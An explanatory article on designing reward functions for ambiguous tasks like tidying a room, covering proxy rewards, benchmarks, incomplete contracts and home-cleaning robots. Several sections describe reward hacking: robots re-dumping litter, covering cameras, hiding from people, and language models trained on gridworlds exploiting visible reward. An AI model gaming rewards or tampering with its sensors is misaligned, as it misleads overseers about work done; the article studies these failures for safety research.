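# Writing reward functions for ambiguous tasks such as tidying a room

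## Rewards, policies and the example room

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, action or change of situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, engineers train an agent to maximise the total of those numbers. The agent may be a program that plays a board game or a robot that moves about a kitchen. It tries different actions, the reward function scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

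This works well where the designer can write down what counts as success, which is harder for tidying a room. Most people can tell at a glance whether a room is tidy, and could tidy it without instructions. Few could state the rule they are using, and two people who share the room may use different rules, but the designer of a tidying robot still has to express tidiness as a numerical reward.

### The room

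The example room has a bin, a shelf and ten pieces of litter on the floor. Five other things are lying about: a vase, a mug, a phone, a candy wrapper and an old ticket stub. The stub looks like rubbish, but someone may be keeping it as a memento. A robot works in the room and takes one action per step.

| Action | What changes |
|---|---|
| Sweep up one piece | One piece of litter goes from the floor into the bin |
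| Tip the bin out | Everything in the bin lands on the floor |
| Move an object | One of the five objects changes place, for instance from the floor to the shelf |
| Bin an object | One of the five objects goes into the bin |
| Wait | The robot changes nothing |

The description includes tipping the bin out because an arm that can empty a bin into a sack can also empty it onto the carpet. The robot could still do this if the designer left the action out.

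### State, action, policy, return

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A robot with cameras and arms qualifies, and so does a chess program.

The state is a description of the room at one moment, detailed enough to predict the result of each action. Suppose it records how many pieces of litter remain on the floor, from 0 to 10, and whether each of the five objects is on the floor, on the shelf or in the bin. That makes 11 × 3⁵ = 2,673 possible states. Adding whether the vase is intact doubles the number to 5,346.

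A real robot has no such description. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that an agent has to build its state from observations, and that the person judging it may be tracking a different state. For example, the owner of the ticket stub remembers the concert, while the robot's cameras pick up only a scrap of printed paper.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For this room, it could be a list of 2,673 actions, one for each state. Russell and Norvig estimate that a lookup table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so engineers use a neural network instead of a list for larger problems. The network takes the state or camera images as input and outputs an action. Training adjusts the network until its actions score well.

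The score comes from outside the policy. Russell and Norvig insist that an outside observer should set the performance measure, their term for the criteria of success, because some agents could not grade their own work and others would delude themselves.

Reward arrives step by step, and the quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number a little below one:

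G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when the last piece of litter goes into the bin, and 0 at every other step. A robot that sweeps without a pause gets that reward on the tenth step. With γ = 0.95, its return is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. A robot that waits ten steps before it starts gets a return of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Without discounting, both returns would be 1, so the score would not favour the robot that started immediately.

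A low discount factor also causes problems. At γ = 0.5, the reward for finishing the floor is worth about 0.002 when the robot begins, so almost any small reward available sooner would outweigh it. Russell and Norvig describe a similar mistake in assessing a vacuuming agent. Measuring the dirt it has cleaned up in the first hour of the day favours agents that start fast and then do little. They recommend measuring over the long run, "be it an eight-hour shift or a lifetime".

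Actions can fail (the vase may slip from the gripper), so training aims for a high average return over many attempts. The size of that return matters only for comparing policies. Van Roy notes that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policies score higher. For the added constant, this holds when all attempts run equally long. If the robot can end an attempt early, an extra +1 per step rewards it for taking longer.

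### Why chess is the easier case

Van Roy states the whole reward function for chess in one sentence: 1 for a winning state, −1 for a losing state, and 0 for every other position (leaving draws aside). This makes it clear that the player values only winning for its own sake. Everything else, such as protecting the queen, matters only as a means to win.

Van Roy says richer tasks are hard to handle this way partly because of their size. They may have infinitely many states, and scoring them all would take too much time and thought. That is true of a real bedroom seen through a camera, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because chess has vastly more positions than the example room has states, and a patient owner could score the room's 2,673 arrangements one by one.

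The owner would get stuck for other reasons. Unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won, no rule determines whether a mug is better on the shelf or within reach of the armchair. It is also unclear which things are only means to a tidy room. For example, it is unclear whether an empty bin is part of a tidy room or just makes the next round of sweeping easier. The ticket stub is harder still, because the right score for binning it depends on whether someone wants it, and none of the 2,673 descriptions include that information. The owner could add it, but the robot would then need a way to find it out.

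### Intended reward and proxy reward

The intended reward is the score that would match what the person wants. Researchers, including Van Roy, often call it the "true" reward. Nobody can write it down in full for a task like tidying a room. The proxy reward is the score the agent actually trains on. A designer may write the proxy by hand or fit a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score a piece of behaviour.

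Training depends only on the proxy reward. Suppose two robots each sweep up all ten pieces of litter, but one then puts the phone on the shelf and the other drops it in the bin. If the proxy counts litter on the floor, both robots earn the same reward, and no amount of further training will teach the second to stop binning the phone. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the intended reward is usually called reward hacking.

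A nearly correct proxy does not always give nearly correct behaviour. Van Roy gives a counterexample with three states in a loop. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through a halfway state with a reward of -1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and starts again. Under the intended reward, the best policy is to keep going round. A proxy could reasonably give M/20 for being at the halfway state, since the goal is close from there.

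If M is 20 and the wait in the common state averages 100 steps, a full round earns 21 units of proxy reward over about 102 steps, or roughly 0.2 per step. An agent that stays in the halfway state earns 1 unit of proxy reward per step, but its intended reward is −1 per step, the worst result this example allows.

The damage depends on the goal being rare. If the wait averages fifteen steps instead of a hundred, going round earns about 1.2 per step under the same proxy, and the agent behaves as intended. So the size of the error in the proxy is a poor guide to the size of the harm, because the same error can be harmless in one room and ruinous in another where the reward the designer cares about takes longer to reach.

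### Where the cleaning robot comes from

Van Roy quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want.

The household version goes back at least to Russell and Norvig, who used an agent that vacuums a dirty floor to show that a performance measure is a choice. One possible measure is the amount of dirt the agent cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A more careful one would also include electricity use and noise. They jokingly suggest a third, which gives top marks to an agent that cleans quietly and has time to go windsurfing at the weekend. They add in a footnote that measuring the dirt collected gives a clever agent a reason to bring in more dirt, and that the cleanness of the floor, the thing one wants to measure, is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

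Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made the cleaning robot a standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They thought the focus on superintelligent machines in much public discussion of such accidents led to needless speculation, and they wanted a list of problems that researchers could run experiments on straight away.

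The list has five problems. Avoiding side effects and avoiding reward hacking are problems that arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the objective is right but takes too many resources to check often. Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (a difference between training conditions and conditions of use) concern what can go wrong during learning even when the objective is correct. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five, and the vase, phone and candy wrapper in the example room come from its office.

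Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to grow as systems became more autonomous, because a machine that acts directly on the world can do harm that people are not in a position to correct. That is a reason to check how autonomous cleaning robots have become.

### Home-cleaning robots in 2026

In 2026, San Francisco residents could hire a humanoid robot to clean their homes. Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026) dates the first American consumer service to 14 May, when Gatsby began charging $150 per apartment. Tau Robotics, a local startup, followed at the end of July with a trial for selected applicants at $30 an hour.

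ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported that when Tau launched its trial, a person operated each robot from a central location with help from AI. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said at the launch that current AI could not fully control a humanoid.

Accounts differ on how humans and the AI share the work. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians in virtual-reality goggles who supervise the AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, reports that a trained operator controls each robot and that the machines are not autonomous. Koch's remarks to CBS fit Min's version better. Koch said the robot does not know where to vacuum and that this is "directed by mostly humans at the moment."

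Reports from later in the year suggest only slightly more autonomy. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a November summary of a test by *MIT Technology Review*, still describes human pilots running the robots. The pilot performs the motions for making beds and folding laundry, and the robot copies them. But Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told the magazine that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. The company had by then done only a couple of hundred cleanings, and on the visit that went better the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. In December Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, again described a person operating each robot with AI assistance. The only reported change is therefore in cleaning floors, where a cleaner needs the least judgement about people's belongings, and the company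 is the only source for it.

In tests, robots have tidied homes without a human pilot. Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot maker Figure, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot to work in them without any new training. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report in Chinese, gives 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. The same hardware had a 9% success rate without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour. According to Hart, the robot succeeded 67% of the time at making beds and 40% at tidying toys.

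腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes Figure's strict scoring. The robot passed a living room only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. The homes and toys were new to the robot, although it had practised the same chores elsewhere. But the test removed the ambiguity of tidying by specifying in advance that the toys belonged in the basket.

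Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of robot capabilities, similarly defines tidying a bedroom as a task in which people can show or tell the robot where each category of item belongs. It rates the task as "validated in lab", the middle of its five grades.

Tau's pilots make those decisions for now, so the company doesn't need a reward function to determine whether a robot should pick up a ticket stub. Tau plans to phase out the pilots around 2028 or 2029. According to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), it prices its cleanings with data collection in mind and trains its models on the footage. Koch told CBS News that the robots will first learn to imitate human performance and then to exceed it. They can learn to imitate the pilots from recordings, but to surpass them, Tau will need some measure of what makes one cleaned room better than another.

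## Saying what counts as tidy

To score a cleaned room, someone first has to decide whether the robot should have thrown away, moved or left alone each object in it. That is easy for the ten pieces of litter in the example room but harder for the other objects, for reasons that differ among them.

### Why an object's right place is unclear

Amodei and colleagues use the candy wrapper and the phone to raise the question of ownership. Their robot should throw out things that probably belong to nobody and put aside things that might belong to somebody. A designer can handle most cases with a list that marks wrappers as rubbish and phones as valuables. For the remaining cases, the robot could ask the people in the office whether they had lost anything, but Amodei and colleagues warn that it may only be able to ask occasionally.

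A demonstration in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) follows roughly this plan. The robot waits until nobody is at the desk, notifies the user, drops an empty juice bottle into the bin and leaves a laptop and power bank alone. Few people would object to those choices, but ownership gets harder to judge when several people's things look alike. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) that puts a robot in simulated households. In one task, a resident who owns a blue-striped cup tells the robot, "Bring my cup." The robot can't tell from the request which cup that is, so it has to remember it from an earlier day.

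The ticket stub may have sentimental value, which an owner's behaviour can sometimes reveal. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a robot sorting the contents of a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. The owner's pause is a clue that the mementos may have sentimental value, but a robot that finds a stub on the floor of an empty room has no such behaviour to observe.

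Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) open *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* with the example of an elaborate Lego sports car, which a person tidying a desk would not take apart and put away. It is harder to know what to do with a half-built car on the floor, because its owner may be coming back to it after dinner or may have given up on it last week. A mug with some coffee left in it raises the same problem. Kwon and colleagues list five states that a cup might be in, each with its own action. For instance, the robot should leave a clean cup alone, wash one with dried residue and throw away one with a crack.

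Tastes differ too. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked people where household objects belong. Respondents agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and less about fruit, medicine and packaged food, which some people keep in a cupboard and others on the counter or in the fridge.

If people with different tastes share a home, the designer also has to decide how much each person's wishes count. Suppose one resident scores the mug at 3 on the shelf and 0 by the armchair, while the other scores it at 0 on the shelf and 2 by the armchair. If the designer adds the scores, the shelf wins by 3 to 2. If the second resident had used numbers ten times as large, the armchair would win by 20 to 3, although neither resident's preference would have changed. The scale of one person's reward function makes no difference on its own, but it can decide the outcome when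 two people's functions are added. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites the general result from economics that people's own assessments of their welfare are not enough to produce a coherent measure for the group. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue.

Kim and colleagues found that situations involving several people were the hardest part of their benchmark for every model they tested. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of those episodes and 83.5% overall. But they wrote each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so the scores measure whether a model can keep track of what each resident knows and wants, not whether it can handle two residents wanting a mug kept in different places.

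### A hundred identical ticket stubs

Suppose robots in many homes find 100 ticket stubs that look exactly alike, all in the same sort of place. Of these, 95 are rubbish and 5 are keepsakes. If a reward function depends only on the camera images, which are the same for all 100 stubs, it has to give the same score for binning each one. Robots that follow it will either bin all the stubs, destroying 5 keepsakes, or leave them all, including 95 pieces of rubbish, on the floor.

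Adding chance to the rule doesn't help. If the robot bins each stub with probability p, it destroys 5p keepsakes on average and leaves 95(1 − p) pieces of rubbish. Let losing a keepsake be k times as bad as leaving a piece of rubbish. The average cost is then

C = 5kp + 95(1 − p)

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. Binning everything gives the lower penalty if k is below 19, and leaving everything does if k is above 19. With k = 50, for example, the penalty is 250 for binning all the stubs and 95 for leaving them all. The designer can use k to choose the less serious mistake, but one of the two will happen.

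Real stubs are never quite identical, and a more careful rule could use the differences to sort some of them. Suppose 60 of the stubs lie next to a bin and are all rubbish, while the other 40 lie on desks and consist of 35 pieces of rubbish and 5 keepsakes. A rule that takes location into account can safely bin the 60, but the same argument then applies to the 40 on desks. Better cameras and longer formulas can keep splitting the stubs into smaller groups, but they would solve the problem only if some visible feature separated every keepsake from every piece of rubbish. There may be no such feature, because a person can decide to keep a stub without touching it.

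Kwon and colleagues measured how much gathering more information about objects helps a system decide how to tidy them. They photographed 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces, most of them office desks, and wrote a multiple-choice question about how to tidy each object. Their system used a language model to ask questions about the object, such as whether a car was made of Lego, and to choose an angle for a close-up photograph. A second model then answered the questions from the photograph. After five rounds, the system's accuracy was on average 27.7% higher than that of a version that used only an initial description of the scene. Most of that gain seems to have come from the questions, since the average improvement over a version that asked questions but had only the wide photograph was 6% and not statistically significant.

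Even a person who could look at every photograph often disagreed with the majority answer. The five people who labelled each object agreed 67% of the time on average. The researchers' explanation was that the best way to tidy some objects is unclear from any angle. For example, moving a bag can reveal that the car behind it is an intricate model, but no photograph can show whether the owner means to finish it.

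The owner knows what counts as tidy. The robot can learn this by asking, or from what people in the household say and where they put things, but a more sophisticated formula for scoring camera images cannot supply it.

### How researchers have made tidiness definite

Researchers need a score to compare tidying robots, so they have to settle these questions. The simplest way is to give every object a fixed position. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (Taniguchi, Isobe and colleagues, 2020) simulates the Tidy Up Here task from the World Robot Summit, an international robotics competition held in 2018. In this version, an object is in the wrong place if it is away from its typical tidied position. The robot looks around a tidy room to learn those positions. It then returns scattered objects to them, starting with the ones whose place is clearest, and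 finishes by asking the user about any it doesn't recognise.

Other tests of this kind rely on positions a researcher specified in advance. *RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this requires labelling a goal for every object, which makes large tests expensive. Scoring is easy, since a program only has to compare where each object is with where it should be. But this treats one arrangement of the room as the only correct one. If the mug was on the shelf when the robot learned the room, it counts as misplaced even while someone is drinking from it by the armchair.

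BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities in simulation, allows more freedom. Kant and colleagues classify its goals as predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false. The formulas in *HandMeThat* (2023) give an idea of what such goals look like for cleaning. Two of the conditions for cleaning up after a meal, slightly simplified, are:

∀x, table(x) ⇒ ¬stained(x)

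∃y, bag(y), ∀x, snack(x) ⇒ in(x, y)

The first condition means that no table has a stain on it, and the second means that all the snacks are in one bag. Any arrangement that meets both conditions is acceptable, so the designer doesn't have to choose an exact spot for each snack. But the second condition also requires a snack that someone is halfway through eating to be in the bag.

For the example room, a designer might write ∀x, litter(x) ⇒ in(x, bin). A robot can check whether something is in the bin, but it can't apply the formula to the ticket stub until somebody decides whether the stub is litter.

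Kant and colleagues decided what counts as tidy by vote instead. They recruited 372 people online, who spent 1,633 hours on the study. Each person saw an object and a room and sorted the room's surfaces into three groups: places where the object would be in a tidy house, places where it would be in an untidy one, and places where it was unlikely to be at all. The study covered 268 categories of object, and ten people judged each combination of object and room. A placement counts as correct if more than half of the ten put it in the tidy group.

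Kant and colleagues report "fair to moderate" agreement for about 90% of the data. They measured it with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. "Fair to moderate" usually covers values from about 0.2 to 0.6. They calculated kappa using only the eight responses out of ten that agreed best, so agreement among all ten must have been lower.

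A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If 6 people in 10 would put the mug in a cupboard, a majority vote makes the cupboard correct and the other 4 people's answers wrong. Suppose the room has five objects, each with a 60% majority, and that people's tastes for one object are unrelated to their tastes for another. The chance that a given person agrees with the majority about all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. So a robot that put every object in its most popular place would get at least one wrong for about 92% of people.

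*Housekeep* also includes a softer score, the share of people who agree with a placement. This score reflects disagreement, but a robot maximising it would still always choose the most popular place. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, found that language models picked the user's preferred option in only 28.0% of Housekeep cases without information about the user, and in 47.8% when given rules drawn from a conversation.

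The voting instructions had already removed some of the ambiguity. Kant and colleagues told people to assume each object was in its "base" state, with utensils clean and packaged food unopened, which rules out the half-finished coffee. They also removed very small objects, such as keychains, from the collection.

Sun and colleagues use a list that pairs each object with a container. Their annotators recorded which containers were acceptable for each object, based on its material or size, its function, and safety and hygiene. When several containers were acceptable, a preset order determined the main one, and the others counted as equally correct. The researchers finalized these lists before testing. Their system chose an acceptable container for 92.7% of objects without seeing any examples, and for 94.6% after seeing two examples per container.

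Those figures are much higher than the 23% to 30% of objects that the researchers' robot placed correctly in Housekeep, but the tasks are very different. The Housekeep robot had to explore a house and find the misplaced objects before it could move them. In RoboTidy's sorting test, each scene had only two to five containers, so even a random guess would often have been right. The list also makes no allowance for objects that don't belong in a container. It has actions for placing or tossing an object into a container and for opening and closing containers, but none for leaving a half-built car on the floor.

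*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, gives the robot the household's preferences in a written "household memory" that describes where belongings go and how to sort waste. The robot has to tidy a simulated room without a list of tasks and without disturbing things already in their places. The best system earned 20.7% of the available points for tidying.

Most of that shortfall seems to come from the robot's movements. Across all of Mao and colleagues' household scenarios, 82.1% of the problems involved movements that were not feasible or that stopped short of their target. In a separate test, the robot only had to touch the right object, given someone's preferences or a set of sorting rules, and the best system did so 80% of the time. Written instructions can evidently resolve much of the ambiguity, but they don't help with objects they leave out, such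 as ticket stubs.

Applied to the example room, the methods would give these results:

| Method | Ticket stub | Half-built Lego car | Mug that two residents want in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tidied positions | The robot asks, if it has not seen the stub before | Goes back to where the car stood when the room was tidy | Goes back to where it stood when the room was tidy |
| Logical conditions | Depends on whether the designer counts it as litter | Goes wherever the conditions allow toys | Goes anywhere the conditions allow |
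| Majority vote | Probably too small for the collection | Goes where most people would put a toy | Goes where most people outside the household would put it |
| Object-container list | Goes into a listed container | Goes into a listed container | Goes into any container the annotators accepted |
| Household memory | Follows the written rules, if they cover it | Stays only if the memory gives the floor as its place | Follows whoever wrote the memory |

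### When values conflict

All of these methods assume that a correct answer exists. Han and colleagues built a benchmark of household situations that may not have one. In one situation, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears. The robot could put safety first and mop the floor, or it could try to comfort her.

The benchmark has 8,707 situations and 59,612 possible actions. Each situation comes with an image from the robot's point of view and a description of what the robot is doing. Language models wrote the situations, using profiles of people from 64 countries in the World Values Survey to make the households more varied. They also wrote imagined reactions from the people in each scene and used those reactions to label the value each action served. Automatic checks and a manual review of the images removed nearly half of the original 16,000 situations.

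Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which roboticists use to plan a robot's actions from images and text. When told to choose the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave less weight to privacy. A tidying robot with those priorities might do well at clearing things people could trip over but open a box of letters it should have left closed.

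The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value was the one behind their earlier choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it was a different value. Random choice would have scored about 20%. The models did poorly partly because they misjudged which value an action served, but even when they judged this correctly, they followed the instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

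Robots may be able to follow a household's priorities better than this test suggests, because most of the models in it were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Additional training on the benchmark raised the score of one of the smallest from 18% to 78% in cases where the instruction went against its first choice. Kim and colleagues ran a similar check on seven much stronger models by reversing some of the house rules, such as by having children served before their elders. The models passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original rules. Admittedly, a rule about who eats first is easier to apply than an instruction to prioritise privacy.

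Neither test involved real residents. Both measure whether a model can act on stated priorities, but people who share a living room may never have stated any.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

People hire cleaners without writing most of this down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how that can work by comparing a reward function to a contract. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that a contract can't cover everything. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties can't foresee every event, writing more clauses takes time and money, and a court can't verify some of the relevant facts.

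Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. The designer may not think of ticket stubs, or may think of them and decide that an exception isn't worth the effort. It's also possible that nobody knows how to train a robot to recognise a keepsake. Some gaps are deliberate, because the designer plans to revise the reward after seeing the robot at work, much as the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard errors in reward functions as routine and largely unavoidable.

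Contracts still work because law and shared norms fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

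The comparison depends on the worker knowing the norm and having a reason to follow it. Robots have come much closer to knowing such norms since 2018. The language model that Kwon and colleagues used in 2023 could infer that a Lego car on display should stay where it was. The designer still has to supply the reason, by making the norm affect the robot's reward or its choice of actions. A robot trained only to reduce the amount of litter loses no reward by ignoring a norm, even if it can describe that norm perfectly.

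Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can solve this by building a community's norms into the robot, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. What people want depends too much on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. They conjecture that a robot will need some way to consult the norms around it as new situations arise. This is a research agenda without a working method.

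Norms also give limited help with the ticket stub. No custom determines which 5 of the 100 are keepsakes, and a human cleaner on the first day wouldn't know either. But the cleaner does have a norm for cases of doubt, which is to put the thing on the shelf or ask about it. A robot could follow that norm without knowing anything about the concert.

The comparison with contracts also matters when designers choose what to reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example about paying teachers from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If pay depends on test scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though test scores are easy to measure.

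For a tidying robot, litter is easier to measure than care with people's belongings. Suppose the reward combines an accurate count of litter with a rough estimate of whether the robot has disturbed anything that matters to someone. If the litter count carries too much weight, the robot will bin objects that might not be litter to improve the count. The designer may get a better-tidied room by giving the litter count less weight, even though it is the more accurate measure.

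## Paying for cleaning or paying for a clean room

Suppose the designer has settled which things count as litter and only wants the ten pieces off the floor. The obvious reward is one point for each piece the robot sweeps into the bin. Because this rewards the act of cleaning, a robot that can tip the bin out can keep earning points by spilling the litter and sweeping it up again.

### The re-dumping loop

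A robot with 100 steps earns 10 points if it sweeps up all ten pieces and then waits. If it instead tips the bin out after every ten pieces and starts again, each 11-step cycle earns 10 points. Nine cycles earn 90 points in 99 steps, and the robot can use the last step to sweep up one more piece, for a total of 91.

With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.95, the return for sweeping the floor once is

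1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 8.0

The looping robot collects that amount again every 11 steps, shrunk by 0.95¹¹ each time:

8.0 / (1 − 0.95¹¹) ≈ 18.6

A short test would miss the problem because the two robots behave identically for ten steps, and the looping one's total reward doesn't exceed the other's until step 12.

In their footnote about the agent that brings in its own dirt, Russell and Norvig warned that "you often get what you ask for". Amodei and colleagues likewise worried that their office robot, if rewarded for cleaning up messes, "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward".

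Eveleth's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* describes a similar problem at an oceanarium in Mississippi. Trainers gave the dolphins fish for bringing them rubbish from the pool, and gave the same amount for a scrap as for something large. Kelly began hiding rubbish under a rock and handing it over in small pieces. The staff found the pile only when they drained the pool. A robot could do much the same by tearing a newspaper into strips, so preventing it from tipping out the bin would not be enough.

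Penalizing the robot for effort barely helps. Suppose every action except waiting loses the robot c points. A full cycle then earns 10 − 11c, which is negative only if c is above 10/11, or about 0.91. But sweeping up a piece earns 1 − c, so a penalty above 1 stops the robot from cleaning at all. The designer would have to set c between 0.91 and 1, or between 0.99 and 1 with 100 pieces of litter.

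Counting what is in the bin at the end removes the loop, because tipping the bin out lowers the count. The code for *The Vacuum World*, a University of Washington teaching simulation, scores the agent this way. It gives 100 points for each piece of dirt inside the agent, then subtracts 1 point per step and 1,000 points if the agent fails to return to its starting point. An agent that could fetch dirt from outside would still gain points by doing so.

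These sums show which behaviour earns the most reward, but a robot may not learn it in training. An AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that trained agents do not generally set out to maximise reward. On this view, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish, seeking it and putting it away. If the robot never happened to tip the bin out during training, it might simply learn to clean well.

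Experience with similar loops suggests that designers shouldn't count on this. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simpler version on a small grid, where a boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as going round the track. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures its net progress.

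Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of these grids. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward, and those with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow. These models had scored poorly on both measures before training, but afterwards they earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without this training and earned 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. The visible reward was therefore nearly the same for completing laps as for stepping on and off one arrow.

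Çağatan and Zhao say this happened because the trained models found the loop early and never tried a full lap. That supports TurnTrout's point that the outcome depends on what the agent tries during training, though here what the models tried led to the wrong behaviour. The incentive to loop is stronger in the example room, where looping earns nine times as much as stopping.

### Paying for the state of the floor

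The loop raises the robot's total reward because the robot gains a point when litter leaves the floor and loses nothing when litter returns. One fix is to subtract a point for each piece that returns, which is a simple case of the potential functions in the next section. The other is to reward the robot for the state of the room rather than for events.

Slides for an AI course at Drake University show both kinds of measure for a vacuum cleaner. The event-based measure gives one point for each square cleaned. The state-based one gives one point for each clean square at every time step, minus one for each move. For the example room, a simple state-based reward is −1 for each piece of litter on the floor after each step.

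The robot that sweeps straight through leaves nine pieces after the first step, eight after the next and none after the tenth. Its total is −(9 + 8 + … + 0) = −45. The looping robot loses the same 45 points in each cycle, plus 10 on the step when it tips out the bin. It loses 495 points over nine cycles and another 9 on the last step, which leaves nine pieces on the floor, so its total is −504.

| Behaviour over 100 steps | +1 per piece swept | −1 per piece on the floor after each step |
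|---|---|---|
| Sweeps up ten pieces, then waits | 10 | −45 |
| Sweeps up ten, tips the bin out, repeats | 91 | −504 |
| Waits throughout | 0 | −1,000 |

No policy can score higher than −45. The robot removes at most one piece per step, so at least 10 − t pieces remain after t steps, for t up to 10. Sweeping without a pause reaches that minimum at every step, so it is the best policy for any discount factor. The robot also no longer gains by tearing up newspapers, since that puts more pieces on the floor.

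### Rewards computed from sensors

The figures in the table assume a correct count of the litter. Suppose instead that a program counts only the pieces visible to the robot's camera. A robot that covers the lens on its first step gets a total of 0, which is better than −45, while all ten pieces stay on the floor. Dragging a rug over the litter also scores better than sweeping if it takes no more than five steps. Amodei and colleagues describe both tricks, and add that the robot might hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes.

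Rewarding the robot for each piece it sweeps up doesn't give it an incentive to blind itself, because it earns no reward when it can't see. Rewarding it for the clean floor its camera can see would also avoid this incentive, but the robot could then earn a high reward by finding a clean corner and keeping its camera pointed there.

Leike and colleagues built a small test of this problem with tomato plants. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent earns reward for the number that look watered. If the agent steps onto a square with a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points of visible reward when Çağatan and Zhao gave it the test, but only 3.4 for plants that were actually watered. Their prompt didn't describe the task, so the gap shows how much the reward can differ from the state of the plants,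 not that the model disobeyed a clear request.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that such tests are unfair, because how could the agent know that the bucket is a cheat and not a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once? It can't tell from the reward alone, since both would earn the maximum. The agent needs another source of information about the plants, and Leike and colleagues cite work showing that agents with several sources can detect and discard corrupted observations. In the example room, a ceiling camera would expose a covered lens, but a rug would hide the litter from both cameras.

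In principle, a better formula could solve the problem. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward based on the robot's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective. For the room, it would score the amount of litter probably there, given everything the robot has seen and done. If the robot saw ten pieces and then covered its lens, the estimate would stay at ten, and the trick would lose it 1,000 points. If it covered the lens after clearing the floor, the estimate would have to rise at the rate people usually drop things. Amodei and colleagues say that such rewards are often too complicated to use. The calculation also has to run on some physical device, which a sufficiently capable robot could tamper with.

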